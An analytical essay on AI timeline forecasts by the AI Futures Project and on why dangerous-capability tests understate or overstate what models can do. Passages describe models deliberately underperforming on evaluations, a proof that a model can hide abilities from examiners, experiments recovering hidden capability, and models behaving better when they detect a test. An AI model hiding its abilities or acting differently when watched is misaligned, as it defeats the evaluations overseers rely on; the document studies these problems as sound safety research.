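A forecaster can correct a model for a growth rate that looks too low, but the model probably also contains mistakes that nobody has noticed. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*, has dealt with this problem publicly since April 2025. Its members publish the model's output separately from their all-things-considered forecasts, which adjust that output by judgement. Eli Lifland, one of the group's main modellers, has repeatedly moved his date later because he thinks the model's unknown flaws are more likely to make its dates too early than too late. In November 2026 the whole group decided that its recent dates had been too late.

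### From task lengths to a date

The group's models estimate when AI will fully automate coding at a leading AI company. The April 2025 version forecast the arrival of the "superhuman coder", an AI that can do anything the company's best programmer can do, much faster and more cheaply. Since December 2025 the group has mainly forecast the slightly weaker "automated coder". A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its programmers than stop using AI for coding.

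Both versions started from METR's time horizon, measured at 80% success. The forecaster decided how long a horizon the milestone required and extended the trend until it reached that length. In the April 2025 model, the horizon started at 15 minutes and took 4.5 months to double. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 10 years, while Nikola Jurkovic, the other main forecaster, thought 1.5 months would be enough.

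The model gave about equal weight to two growth curves. In one, every doubling takes the same time. In the other, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so n doublings take 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. With 2,000 working hours in a year, the waits are:

| Horizon required | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work | 45 months | 29 months |
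| 10 years of work | 73 months | 37 months |

The model then shortened these waits because better AI should speed up the research that produces the next AI. It ran many simulations with different parameter values to get a distribution of dates. The group preferred a second method, which began with a guess at when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. It then added time for several gaps between that benchmark and real work.

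With Lifland's parameters, the preferred method gave a median of December 2028 for the arrival of the superhuman coder, while his own median was 2030. He expected the factors the model left out to delay it on balance, though he had no particular omission in mind that would shift the date by a year or more.

### Whether judgement should override a fit

In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, attacked the April model at length in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. titotal objected that the group presented guesses as if they were extrapolations from data. The clearest example was RE-Bench, for which the group's write-up showed an S-shaped curve fitted to past scores. The curve gave an 80% range of early 2026 to early 2027 for matching the best humans, but the simulations instead used ranges that the forecasters had chosen: September 2025 to January 2031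 for Lifland and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic.

Lifland and his colleagues replied that a forecaster should depart from a fitted curve when there is reason to think it is wrong. Lifland thought the curve understated the uncertainty. According to the write-up, it also probably rose slightly too fast, because the first quarter of 2025 had passed without a new record score. Lifland and his colleagues agreed that they should have made it clearer that the curve only informed their dates, and they later dropped RE-Bench from the model.

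The fit depended partly on judgement. Scores on an S-shaped curve give little evidence of where it will level off until it has clearly begun to flatten, so the group assumed a ceiling of 2.0, a third above its estimate for the best humans. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the curve was already almost flat and AI never reached the human level. Nobody believed that result, including titotal. Overriding the fit was therefore reasonable in principle, and Lifland's much wider range matched the reason he gave. Jurkovic's range is harder to defend on the published reasoning, because correcting a curve that rises too fast should make the dates later, and his were earlier.

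The critique also found that the model behaved badly when run backwards. It implied that AI research was about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, although Jurkovic's own estimate of AI's contribution was 3% to 30%. The cause was a mistake in how the code filled in the speed-up between the present (1.1x) and the superhuman coder (8.5x). Halfway there, it used the geometric mean of the two, about 3.1x. Lifland had meant to apply the geometric mean only to the part above 1, which gives

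1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.9x.

Correcting this moved the simpler method's median nine months later. Together with other corrections that critics prompted, this change moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029.

The AI Futures Project and titotal never settled their dispute over the shape of the curve. If each doubling takes 10% less time, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whether it starts at 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. titotal thought this showed that the curve made no sense. The group answered that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the ease of a doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. It also argued that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by definition, so growth has to speed up eventually. That is a fair argument for an eventual speedup, but it gives little indication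 of whether the speedup begins at a horizon of an hour or a year.

titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend with the same METR data. They put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never. *AI 2027* had chosen a narrow slice of those possibilities, and titotal thought that even its wide ranges greatly understated the uncertainty. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* traces much of the disagreement to how closely a model has to match past data, and thinks that titotal sometimes asked for too much. The six curves are a good argument for a wider range. They don't support Lifland's shift or count against it, because they lie on both sides of his date.

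### Five years from four corrections

The AI Futures Project rebuilt its model in December 2025. The simpler April method, with Lifland's median parameters and accelerating growth, had forecast a superhuman coder in January 2027, while the new model forecast one in December 2031. *AI Futures Model* (2025) breaks the difference down roughly as follows.

| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
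| Leading company's computing power and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Experiments need scarce computing power as well as labour | 1 year |
| Updated parameters, mostly for the growth of time horizons | 1 year |

The two-year item had several causes. The old model contained an unnoticed assumption that improving AI software never gets harder, so a research team working twice as fast would make progress twice as fast forever. It also used too large a speed-up from AI in the years before full automation. Half of the excess came from the mistake described above and half from an optimistic formula. Only about 0.6 years of the total came from new evidence, which was that 80% horizons had grown more slowly than the model predicted.

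All four changes delayed the date, but this is only limited support for Lifland's view of unknown flaws. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, all four would move the date in the same direction one time in eight. The breakdown also reports net effects, so each line may hide smaller corrections in the other direction. A better reason to take the pattern seriously is that two of the corrections added diminishing returns and the wait for computing power, which can only slow progress. People building the first version of a model tend to include the things that drive the process and discover the obstacles later.

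After the rebuild, Lifland wrote that he was glad to have pushed his earlier forecast back, and that 2030 now looked better than the old model's December 2028. The new model's date was December 2031, so his shift had covered about half the distance between the two models' dates.

He then adjusted the new output in the same way, moving the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, which lengthened the remaining wait by about a third. His two main reasons were unknown flaws, as before, and the chance that AI companies might run short of training data, which wasn't represented separately in the model. He thought the unknown flaws deserved a smaller correction this time because the group had tested this model much more thoroughly. He also moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, widening the range as well as shifting it.

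Kokotajlo considered the same model and kept its median, which was around the end of 2029 with his parameters. He widened the distribution on both sides, giving a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that artificial general intelligence still wouldn't exist in 2050. His intuition, which had served him well before, was that full automation of coding couldn't be more than five years away, and this favored earlier dates. Caution and Lifland's argument about unknown flaws favored later ones.

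He also mentioned private information that favoured shorter timelines, and said he expected his next revision to shorten his own. A forecast should already include any change the forecaster expects on average, so by that rule he should have moved his median immediately. Three months later he moved it earlier by about a year and a half, though the reasons he gave then were public.

### Shorter dates in 2026

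In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from 2032 to mid-2030. After METR's newest results showed faster growth, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

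In December, Lifland had set his median later than the model's output because he thought the output was too early. Three months later, he revised his median to slightly earlier than that output.

By August the group had supplemented time horizons with two other methods of forecasting when the automated coder would arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on uplift (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). For the uplift method, Kokotajlo started from his estimate of 2x, assumed that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and put the automated coder at 20x. Uplift minus one must then rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, the figure that staff surveys at Anthropic implied, the same calculation gives November 2027.

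All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because he had chosen the parameters for all three and each method assumed that AI would not greatly change the pace of research in the next few months.

Brendan Halstead, who was publishing a forecast with the group for the first time, thought the model's forecast was too certain. It gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead reduced these to 60% and 80%. Widening the range around the same median would have lowered both figures, since the median was before 2030, but the AI Futures Project reports that Halstead also thought unknown factors should move the median later. Some of the known omissions pointed to an earlier date. An early test suggested that a recent Claude model already matched experts at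 choosing between research directions, and the forecasting model's figures for investment in computing were eight months old and probably too low.

Halstead handled the period after full coding automation more explicitly, giving each kind of omission its own distribution instead of guessing whether the net effect of unknown flaws is to delay or to hasten. The model left out the possibility that AI would speed up chip design and production, which could only shorten the period. Halstead therefore gave each simulation a maximum length for the period, equally likely to be two years, five years, ten years or unlimited. The model might also be missing steps that have to happen one after another, so Halstead gave a quarter of the simulations a minimum length of six months.

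In the AI Futures Project's earlier models, a company benefited from a better algorithm immediately. In practice, the company has to train a new AI system with it first. The group had just found this omission, and adding the training time made very rapid progress less likely. It warned that there might be similar things it hadn't thought of.

Before the August update, some members' forecasts allowed for governments or companies deliberately slowing AI down, and others' did not. Since then, all the members have given dates on the assumption that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This change may explain part of the difference between the older forecasts and the newer ones.

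### The November surprise

In November, METR found that progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its earlier pace, mostly because of AI, though it said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put the AI-driven pace at 1.7 times the historical one. Under their own model, which was less than three months old, an AI-driven pace that high by November had been very unlikely. The probability was less than 4% even with Kokotajlo's parameters, the most aggressive in the group.

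In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029, meaning an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Lifland's median was about 2030. Now all the authors expect it in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development by much. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

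They reached these dates by several routes.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| AI's skill at choosing research directions, extended at its recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Extra speed-up from each further point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
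| Uplift reported by staff, extended exponentially | mid-2028 |

The first row deserves the least trust. The group kept its August model and discarded every simulation in which AI contributed too little to the pace, which removed more than 96% of them for Kokotajlo's parameters. The remaining runs have unusual parameter values. In a typical one, AI already had the research judgement of a median human researcher by September 2026. If that is why progress sped up, the February date follows. But if the cause was outside the model, these runs match the observation by accident, and there is no particular reason to trust what they predict afterwards. When the group also required the runs to match an earlier, slower pace of 1.2 times in May, the date moved back.

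A surprise of this size should also reduce confidence in the model. As an illustration, suppose a forecaster was 80% sure of the model's structure in August, and thought that if the structure was wrong there was a 30% chance of seeing a 1.7-fold pace. After seeing it, the chance that the structure is right falls to

(0.8 × 0.04) / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 35%.

The simpler extrapolations avoid this difficulty, and most still point to 2027. As in August, several methods agree, but these extrapolations all rely on recent data from Anthropic, so a problem with that data could make them all wrong.

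Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause in both their parameter values and the model's structure. They describe this analysis as highly preliminary and drew no strong conclusions from it. Their extrapolations do narrow the search, because each additional point on the capability index now seems to speed up research by a larger factor than the last. A model that underestimated this growth would look accurate for a while and then fall behind quickly.

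The error concerns the same part of the model that the group had weakened most in December 2025, when a smaller speed-up from AI accounted for two of the five extra years. METR's estimate puts that speed-up five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, which the rebuild had made look much too fast. The rebuild still corrected two real errors, since progress in software does get harder and the formula was faulty. But those errors may have been offsetting an error in the other direction, like the fitted slope in the friction example.

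METR's estimate could be too high. If the pace is 1.3 times, the low end of its range, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the AI-driven pace would be only 1.24 times. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought METR's redacted report "is missing too much", and Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. Naam's figures for real research tasks also suggest slower progress than *AI 2027* projected. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the group's revision but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting. He also thinks much of the evidence was available months earlier to anyone who believed the companies' reports.

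### Do unknown flaws delay?

If a model leaves out a step, such as retraining, testing or waiting for chips, including it can only add time to the forecast. But a model can also leave out reinforcing feedback, in which better AI speeds up the work that produces still better AI, and including that can only reduce the time. Lifland's argument therefore holds only if the missing steps, together with other missing sources of slowdown such as diminishing returns, would add more time than the missing feedback would remove.

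Suppose a model estimates that a milestone needs four years of work at today's pace. The model leaves out one further year of work and the pace's continuous growth at 25% a year. With that growth, work that would take w years at today's pace takes ln(1 + 0.25w) / 0.25 years.

| What the forecaster adds to the model | Wait |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.0 years |
| The missing step | 5.0 years |
| The missing feedback | 2.8 years |
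| Both | 3.2 years |
| Both, if AI can't speed up the missing step | 3.8 years |

The missing year of work would add a full year without the feedback, but it adds less than half a year with it, because AI speeds up the extra work too. A forecaster who finds a missing step and adds its whole length may therefore overcorrect. The step keeps its full length only if it can't be sped up, so it matters what the bottlenecks at AI companies are. According to Mowshowitz, METR found none that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

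Lifland weighs known omissions against unknown flaws differently for different questions. In December 2025 he moved his forecast for the automated coder later. For the period between the automated coder and superintelligence, he also expected the model's unknown flaws to mean slower progress, but thought that its known omissions outweighed them, mainly the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. He therefore raised the chance of completing that period within three years from 43% to 60%. The same approach would suit the earlier period, because a named omission with a known direction should count for more than a general suspicion.

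The group's own revisions give some evidence about which kind of flaw dominates.

| When | What changed | Effect on forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Correction of the formula for AI's speed-up | Later |
| December 2025 | Diminishing returns and scarce computing power for experiments | Later |
| December 2025 | Slower expected growth in computing power and staff | Later |
| Early 2026 | Faster growth of time horizons in METR's data | Earlier |
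| August 2026 | Time needed to retrain models | Later |
| November 2026 | METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic | Earlier |

The forecasters' repairs to the model mostly moved the dates later, while their new measurements of the world mostly moved them earlier, except for the slow growth in 80% horizons in 2025. Lifland was probably right about the bugs and oversimplifications he had in mind. But if the November view is correct, he was wrong to base the direction of the whole adjustment on them, because an underestimate of how much AI was speeding up research mattered more. Six changes by one small group are too few to establish a rule, and several of them concern the same part of the model.

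Unknown flaws can also seem to favor delay when they don't, if errors are multiplicative. If a four-year wait is equally likely to turn out half as long or twice as long, the average of the two possible waits is five years, but the chance of arrival within four years is still 50%. This kind of uncertainty justifies a longer late tail without changing the median. Moving the median, as Lifland did, requires a belief that flaws which cause delay are more likely or proportionally larger. Past repairs to the model give him some basis for that belief, but less with each new repair, so he made his adjustment smaller, much as the British Treasury reduces its uplift when planners deal with a risk.

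These forecasts can't yet be checked against outcomes, because nobody has built a superhuman coder, an automated coder or a superhuman AI researcher by these definitions. An old forecast can only be compared with a newer one, usually by the same people. Lifland's first adjustment, from December 2028 to 2030, seemed justified in December 2025, when the new model's forecast was December 2031. But by November 2026 he expected a superhuman AI researcher, a more advanced milestone than a superhuman coder, in 2027. If he is right, the unadjusted forecast was already too late, and his adjustment added a year or more to the error. Another revision could reverse that assessment again.

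The end of 2027 will be the first real test of the forecast, but the result may be hard to interpret. The forecast assumes that nobody slows AI down by much, and the post that announced it also included a call for the companies to pause. If they do pause and there is no superhuman AI researcher by then, that won't show that the date was wrong.

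## Dangerous-capability tests as lower bounds

Before releasing a new model, AI companies test whether it could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network or making a biological weapon. Success shows that the model can do the task, but failure shows only that it didn't do it with the elicitation the testers used, meaning the prompting, tools, computing time and extra training that bring out what a model can do. Later users may have better tools, more money or more patience, so testers usually treat the measured ability as a lower bound on what others could get from the model.

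A test with few attempts can miss a capability by chance. If a model fails a task five times out of five, its true success rate could still be as high as 45%, because a model with that rate would fail five times running about 5% of the time. Even a low success rate can be enough for a persistent user. A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts is nearly useless to someone who gets one attempt, but someone who can try 100 times and recognise a success has a 63% chance of getting at least one.

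### What makes the error one-sided

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, write a test score roughly as

score = ability + effect of wording + effect of settings + effect of context + random error.

Most published scores rest on the assumption that everything except ability is random error. Jo and Wilson argue that wording, settings and surrounding text shift an AI model's scores systematically. In their worked examples, they assume that the effects of wording average to zero across all the natural ways of asking a question, so any single wording can make the score too high or too low.

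A tester looking for dangerous capabilities wants to know what the most effective user could get from a model. The tester's wording, settings and tools can at most match the best possible combination, so apart from random error and grading mistakes, the score can only be too low. The direction of the error depends on which user the question is about. A score of 40% might be too low for a skilled user but too high for a typical one.

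### A proof that failures can't show absence

A model might also fail on purpose. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves a limit on what anyone can learn from such a model's answers. The argument is about which inputs a person or model can tell apart.

Suppose an examiner can tell red cards from green ones but sees all reds as the same. An examinee who can also tell crimson from scarlet can answer "red" to both and look exactly like someone who sees no difference. An examinee who can't tell red from green has to give the same answer to both, and will get one wrong if the examiner shows both cards. Someone can therefore hide the ability to see a distinction but can't reliably fake it.

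An examinee that passes every test must therefore draw at least the examiner's distinctions, and may draw any number of others. Only a cooperative examinee's failure shows that it lacks one of those distinctions. Mahran defines a cooperative examinee as one that knows which distinctions the examiner draws and passes whenever its own distinctions allow it to. By this definition, a willing model isn't cooperative if it misunderstands what the examiner wants. The proof also assumes that the examiner tries every input and that the examinee remembers nothing from one question to the next.

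Under these assumptions, an examiner who used failures to catch models that hide their abilities would flag every model that really is weaker and miss every perfect imitator. Harder questions wouldn't help, because the imitator can fail those too.

The result is limited because telling inputs apart is necessary for a skill but not enough. A program that copies its input tells all inputs apart but can do nothing useful. Mahran also proves only that a perfect imitation exists, not that any model could work it out. So failing a test doesn't suggest that a model has a hidden ability. But a company that argues from tests alone that its model lacks an ability has to assume that the model was cooperating.

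Testers can uncover more of a model's ability by changing the model itself. Mahran reviews experiments on models that researchers had trained or told to underperform. In a 2025 study by Hofstätter and colleagues, better prompting recovered hidden knowledge on multiple-choice questions, but on a coding task one kind of model recovered its ability only after fine-tuning (a small amount of extra training). Tice and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the weights of models told to underperform, and scores rose significantly in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. Noise normally makes a model worse, so the rise suggests that the noise disrupted the underperformance before it damaged the skill.

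### Early estimates of the gap

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to put many kinds of elicitation on one scale by estimating how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. In one case, a model generated 100 answers to each mathematics problem and a second, fine-tuned copy chose the best. A model with 6 billion parameters did better this way than one with 175 billion, which had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was equivalent to more than a 26-fold increase in training compute.

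| Technique | Equivalent increase in training compute | One-time cost, as a share of training | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20x | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Asking it to reason step by step | over 9x | none | 10x |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers | over 26x | 0.05% | 200x |
| Letting it plan, test and revise as an agent | over 10x | none | 80x |

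Most of the techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase. These figures are out of date because developers now build step-by-step reasoning and tool use into their models. The figures still show how much capability a test in 2022 could have missed, and how little a user would have had to spend to find it.

The figures came from papers that introduced the techniques, and the researchers had reason to choose benchmarks that made their techniques look good. A figure can also be large because extra training hardly helps on the benchmark used. For one combination of techniques on a mathematics benchmark, a simple extrapolation gave a 1.2-million-fold increase. Davidson and colleagues considered some of these estimates implausible.

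### Giving models more time

More recent experiments vary the computing time directly. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, mainly at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They raised the number of tokens (pieces of text) a model could read and write per attempt, summarised earlier work when it grew too long, and let the model submit up to 999 answers. In half the runs, they told the model whether each answer was right.

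| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench, computer tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software repairs | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
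| HealthBench, medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

No single correction would suit all five benchmarks. The FrontierMath figure is also rough, because it comes from only 12 problems and varied a lot between models.

The software figures are small partly because testers already use large token budgets on software tasks. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that success on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25% between one million and ten million tokens. A tester who stopped at one million would have missed that gain. On TerminalBench, all six models were still improving at ten million, so the whole gap is larger than 1.3 points.

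The gap between measured and actual capability may be growing. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the newer ones mostly kept improving as the budget rose. If each generation makes better use of extra time, tests with a fixed budget understate the rate of progress as well as the current level. A forecaster who extrapolates from those scores would then predict dangerous capabilities too late, and the error would grow with each generation.

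A fixed token budget also understates ability on long tasks, because it runs out on them first. AISI estimates that The Last Ones, its simulated attack on a corporate network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. According to The Decoder, models solved about 8% of the institute's cyber tasks only with budgets above ten million tokens, and some needed 50 million. A test can also understate ability if it has too few hard tasks, as with METR's time horizons. Even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, the newest models solved nearly all of AISI's longest narrow cyber tasks.

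McFadyen and colleagues call their results a lower bound because they used one simple set-up and didn't tailor it to each benchmark. But their scoring was generous, because they counted an attempt as a success if any of its answers was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25 points when the model was told whether it was right, but only 9 when it wasn't. In the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks when the researchers counted only the first or last answer.

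The relevant figure for a threat depends on whether the attacker can check the model's work. A hacker soon learns whether an attack on a server has worked, so the score with feedback is a fair guide. Someone following a model's advice in a laboratory may discover a mistake weeks later or never, so they can't get most of the larger gain.

### Giving models better tools

A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which the same model scored from 20% to 80% on 89 computer tasks, depending on the harness. That difference is much larger than any average gain from extra time in the table above.

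In their own experiment, the researchers planted nine security flaws in a program and had a very small model look for them. With a pipeline that included hand-written rules for spotting suspicious code and a prepared collection of exploits, the model found all nine. Without those components, it found none that the researchers could confirm by crashing the program, although it pointed to the right line of code for two.

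A test of the model alone would have missed what the whole pipeline could do. But the people who wrote the rules and exploits supplied most of the skill, so it would be wrong to credit the model with finding nine flaws. To estimate what an attacker could do, a tester has to decide whether the attacker could build or obtain such a pipeline, because an estimate of zero flaws is far too low if the attacker could, and an estimate of nine is far too high otherwise.

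### How far published studies lag behind

Readers of academic research face a further gap, because researchers often test models that are already out of date. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) identified 18,574 papers from 2022 to early 2026 that tested language models in medicine, law, coding and other fields. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare the best model in each paper with the best one available at the time of testing.

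The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year. Naam's rule of thumb is that five points double the 80% time horizon, so a 10.45-point gap is a factor of about four in time horizon.

That figure depends heavily on the assumed delay between testing and publication, because most papers don't give the dates of their tests. Gringras and Salahshoor assumed 180 days. Assuming a full year reduces the median gap to 3.8 points, and assuming no delay raises it to 14.8. In the 746 papers that gave a date and could be scored, the median gap was 3.5 points, or a factor of about 1.6 in time horizon. These papers aren't a random sample, since medical papers give dates much more often than coding papers. The direction of the gap was the same in every version of the analysis, but for correcting the lag, the smaller figure deserves at least as much confidence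 as the larger one.

The papers' wording makes the lag more misleading. About half of the abstracts stated conclusions about AI in general instead of the model tested. Of the papers on models that can reason at length before answering, only 21% reported anywhere in the full text whether that feature was on. But Gringras and Salahshoor stress that a study's conclusion can still be right even if the model it tested was behind the best one. A newer model might fail the same test, and only repeating the study would show whether it does.

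### When tests make models look too capable

The evidence so far mostly concerns scores that are too low. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) lists reasons why scores can be too high as well as too low.

| Why a benchmark score may be too high | Why it may be too low |
|---|---|
| Developers can train models on any task precise enough to grade automatically | Thorough elicitation costs too much to repeat over hundreds of tasks |
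| Test questions, or close copies, leak into training data | An average hides what a model can do at its best |
| Real work has unclear instructions and unexpected problems | Models get stuck on obstacles unrelated to the skill, which a person could clear |

A test score can overstate a model's capability, in which case it isn't a lower bound. For example, if a model has memorised the answers to a virology exam, a high score doesn't show that it could solve a new problem in a laboratory. Even without memorisation, a pass is a lower bound only for the task tested, and the same model may do worse on messier real work.

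Human help can also shift the result in either direction. Kapoor and colleagues asked an AI agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some login details. The experiment cost about $1,000. Writing the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had approved it.

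The intervention hardly matters if the question is what a person with an AI agent could achieve, and forbidding it would have made the agent look much less capable than it was. But reporting a success would be misleading if the question is whether agents can publish apps entirely alone. One successful run is also weak evidence of how often the agent would succeed again.

### Safety margins

If a test may understate what a model can do, a company can act before the measured ability reaches the level it considers dangerous. Davidson and colleagues recommend such a margin so that the model remains safe even after users find better ways to use it. Their example is Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts and treated the danger threshold as reached if it passed half of the tasks.

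METR's success curves give a rough idea of how much warning a 10% pass mark provides. On the two curves that METR's reviewer fitted to Claude Opus 4.6, lowering the pass mark from 50% to 10% credits the model with tasks 10 or 39 times as long. If time horizons double every 131 days, that amounts to 14 or 23 months of progress. The margin is substantial, though the extrapolation is long and dangerous tasks may follow a different curve.

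Lowering the pass mark works only if the model sometimes succeeds. The small model that found none of the planted flaws without its pipeline would have failed at any pass mark above zero. If a model never succeeds without a tool but always succeeds with it, testers need to supply the tool or use an easier task that gives earlier warning.

The companies' policies from 2024 and 2025 dealt with the gap between measured and actual capability in different ways. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 directed testers to use models without the safety training that makes them refuse, and to consider the tools and fine-tuning available to realistic attackers. It also called for an informal forecast of how much results might improve before the next full round of tests. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 specified testing with the best available tools and a model that rarely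 refuses. It described any one round of elicitation as a lower bound, and committed the company to reassess its tests as techniques improved. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 relied more on an explicit margin. It set alert thresholds that a model should cross before reaching a critical level, and allowed the company to adjust them if progress was too fast for the margin. Companies revise these policies often, so the details may have changed.

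Anthropic's approach comes closest to a shift, because it requires someone to estimate the missing improvement. OpenAI tries to shrink the error by testing harder, while Google DeepMind keeps the measurement as it is and moves the point at which it acts. All three approaches require a judgement about the size of the error. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer's policy 75% for matching its elicitation to attackers' resources, and marks it down partly for not specifying what those resources are. Without that information, an outsider can't tell whether a margin is generous or barely adequate.

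### Caution on top of caution

Testers can be cautious at every step by assuming a determined attacker with the best tools and unlimited attempts, and by setting a low pass mark and a low threshold for concern. In the 1980s the economists Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser objected to this practice in health and environmental regulation, where officials often chose a cautious value for each unknown and multiplied the values together. The resulting estimate was far more cautious than any single value, and nobody had decided how cautious it should be overall.

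Suppose a risk is the product of five independent factors. Each is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a normal distribution, and each has the same standard deviation σ on the log scale. The 95th percentile of a factor is 1.645σ above its median. Using that value for all five puts the product 5 × 1.645σ above its own median, but the standard deviation of the product is only √5 × σ. The estimate is therefore

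(5 × 1.645) / √5 ≈ 3.68

standard deviations above the median, close to the 99.99th percentile. The true value has about one chance in 8,500 of being higher.

If the 95th percentile of each of five factors is three times its median, multiplying the 95th percentiles gives 3⁵ = 243 times the median risk, but the 95th percentile of the product is only about 12 times the median. The mean is about three times the median. To get the 95th percentile of the product, an analyst would set each factor at about its 77th percentile.

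Nichols and Zeckhauser worried that this would distort priorities. Suppose two dangers have the same expected harm, but one depends on a single uncertain factor of this kind and the other on five. The stacked estimate for the second would be about 33 times as high, only because it took more steps to calculate. A company that ranked dangers this way would focus on those it understood least, even if others were equally harmful.

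However, the factors may not be independent. A well-funded group of attackers is likely to have better tools, more computing time and more expertise. The table shows the effect when every pair of factors has the same correlation on the log scale.

| Correlation between factors | Percentile of the stacked estimate | Real 95th percentile, relative to the median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.99th | 12x |
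| 0.2 | 99.7th | 27x |
| 0.5 | 98.3th | 70x |
| 1 | 95th | 243x |

With a correlation of 0.5, the stacked estimate is still too high for a 95th percentile, but by a factor of about 3.5 instead of 21.

Overlap has the opposite effect from correlation, though the two are easy to confuse. Davidson and colleagues suspect that when several techniques improve the same skill, multiplying their separate gains overstates the total, as it did with METR's three corrections to a time horizon.

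Gringras and Salahshoor's illustration has this weakness too. They start with a score of 80.8% on a software benchmark and apply nine reductions, such as those for an older model, no tools and no extended reasoning, to get 9.9%. They warn that multiplying the reductions as if they were independent is a simplification, since one kind of elicitation can compensate for another. They also had direct comparisons for only three of the nine, and each of those comparisons also changed the model.

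The other reply to Nichols and Zeckhauser is that choosing a margin is a decision, not a forecast. Like the driver who allows five hours to catch a ferry, a company may reasonably act on a figure it expects to be too high. If underestimating a danger is 19 times as bad as overestimating it by the same amount, the best single figure to act on is the 95th percentile. Acting on the stacked estimate implies a ratio of about 8,500. Someone weighing an engineered pandemic against a delayed product might accept even that ratio, but they should choose it openly and apply it once, to the final distribution.

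Companies have taken precautions without claiming that a model was dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, though it had not established that it did. Two months later OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology while saying it had no definitive evidence that the agent had reached that level. Because both decisions were precautionary, a forecaster would be wrong to treat either as a measurement of what the model could do.

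## Predicting misbehaviour in use from misbehaviour in tests

A company releasing a model also needs to know how often the model will misbehave with ordinary users, for example by lying about its work or going beyond the limits of a task. Testers can measure a rate before release, but the rate in use is likely to differ for three reasons. Tests built to provoke failure make misbehaviour look more common than it is in ordinary conversations. A model that detects signs of a test may behave better than usual, which makes misbehaviour look rarer. And a test of a few thousand conversations will probably miss a failure that occurs once in a million, but that failure can still occur many times in use because users of popular models send billions of messages.

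These biases don't all point the same way, so whether the measured rate is too high or too low depends on their sizes.

### Prompts that caused trouble before

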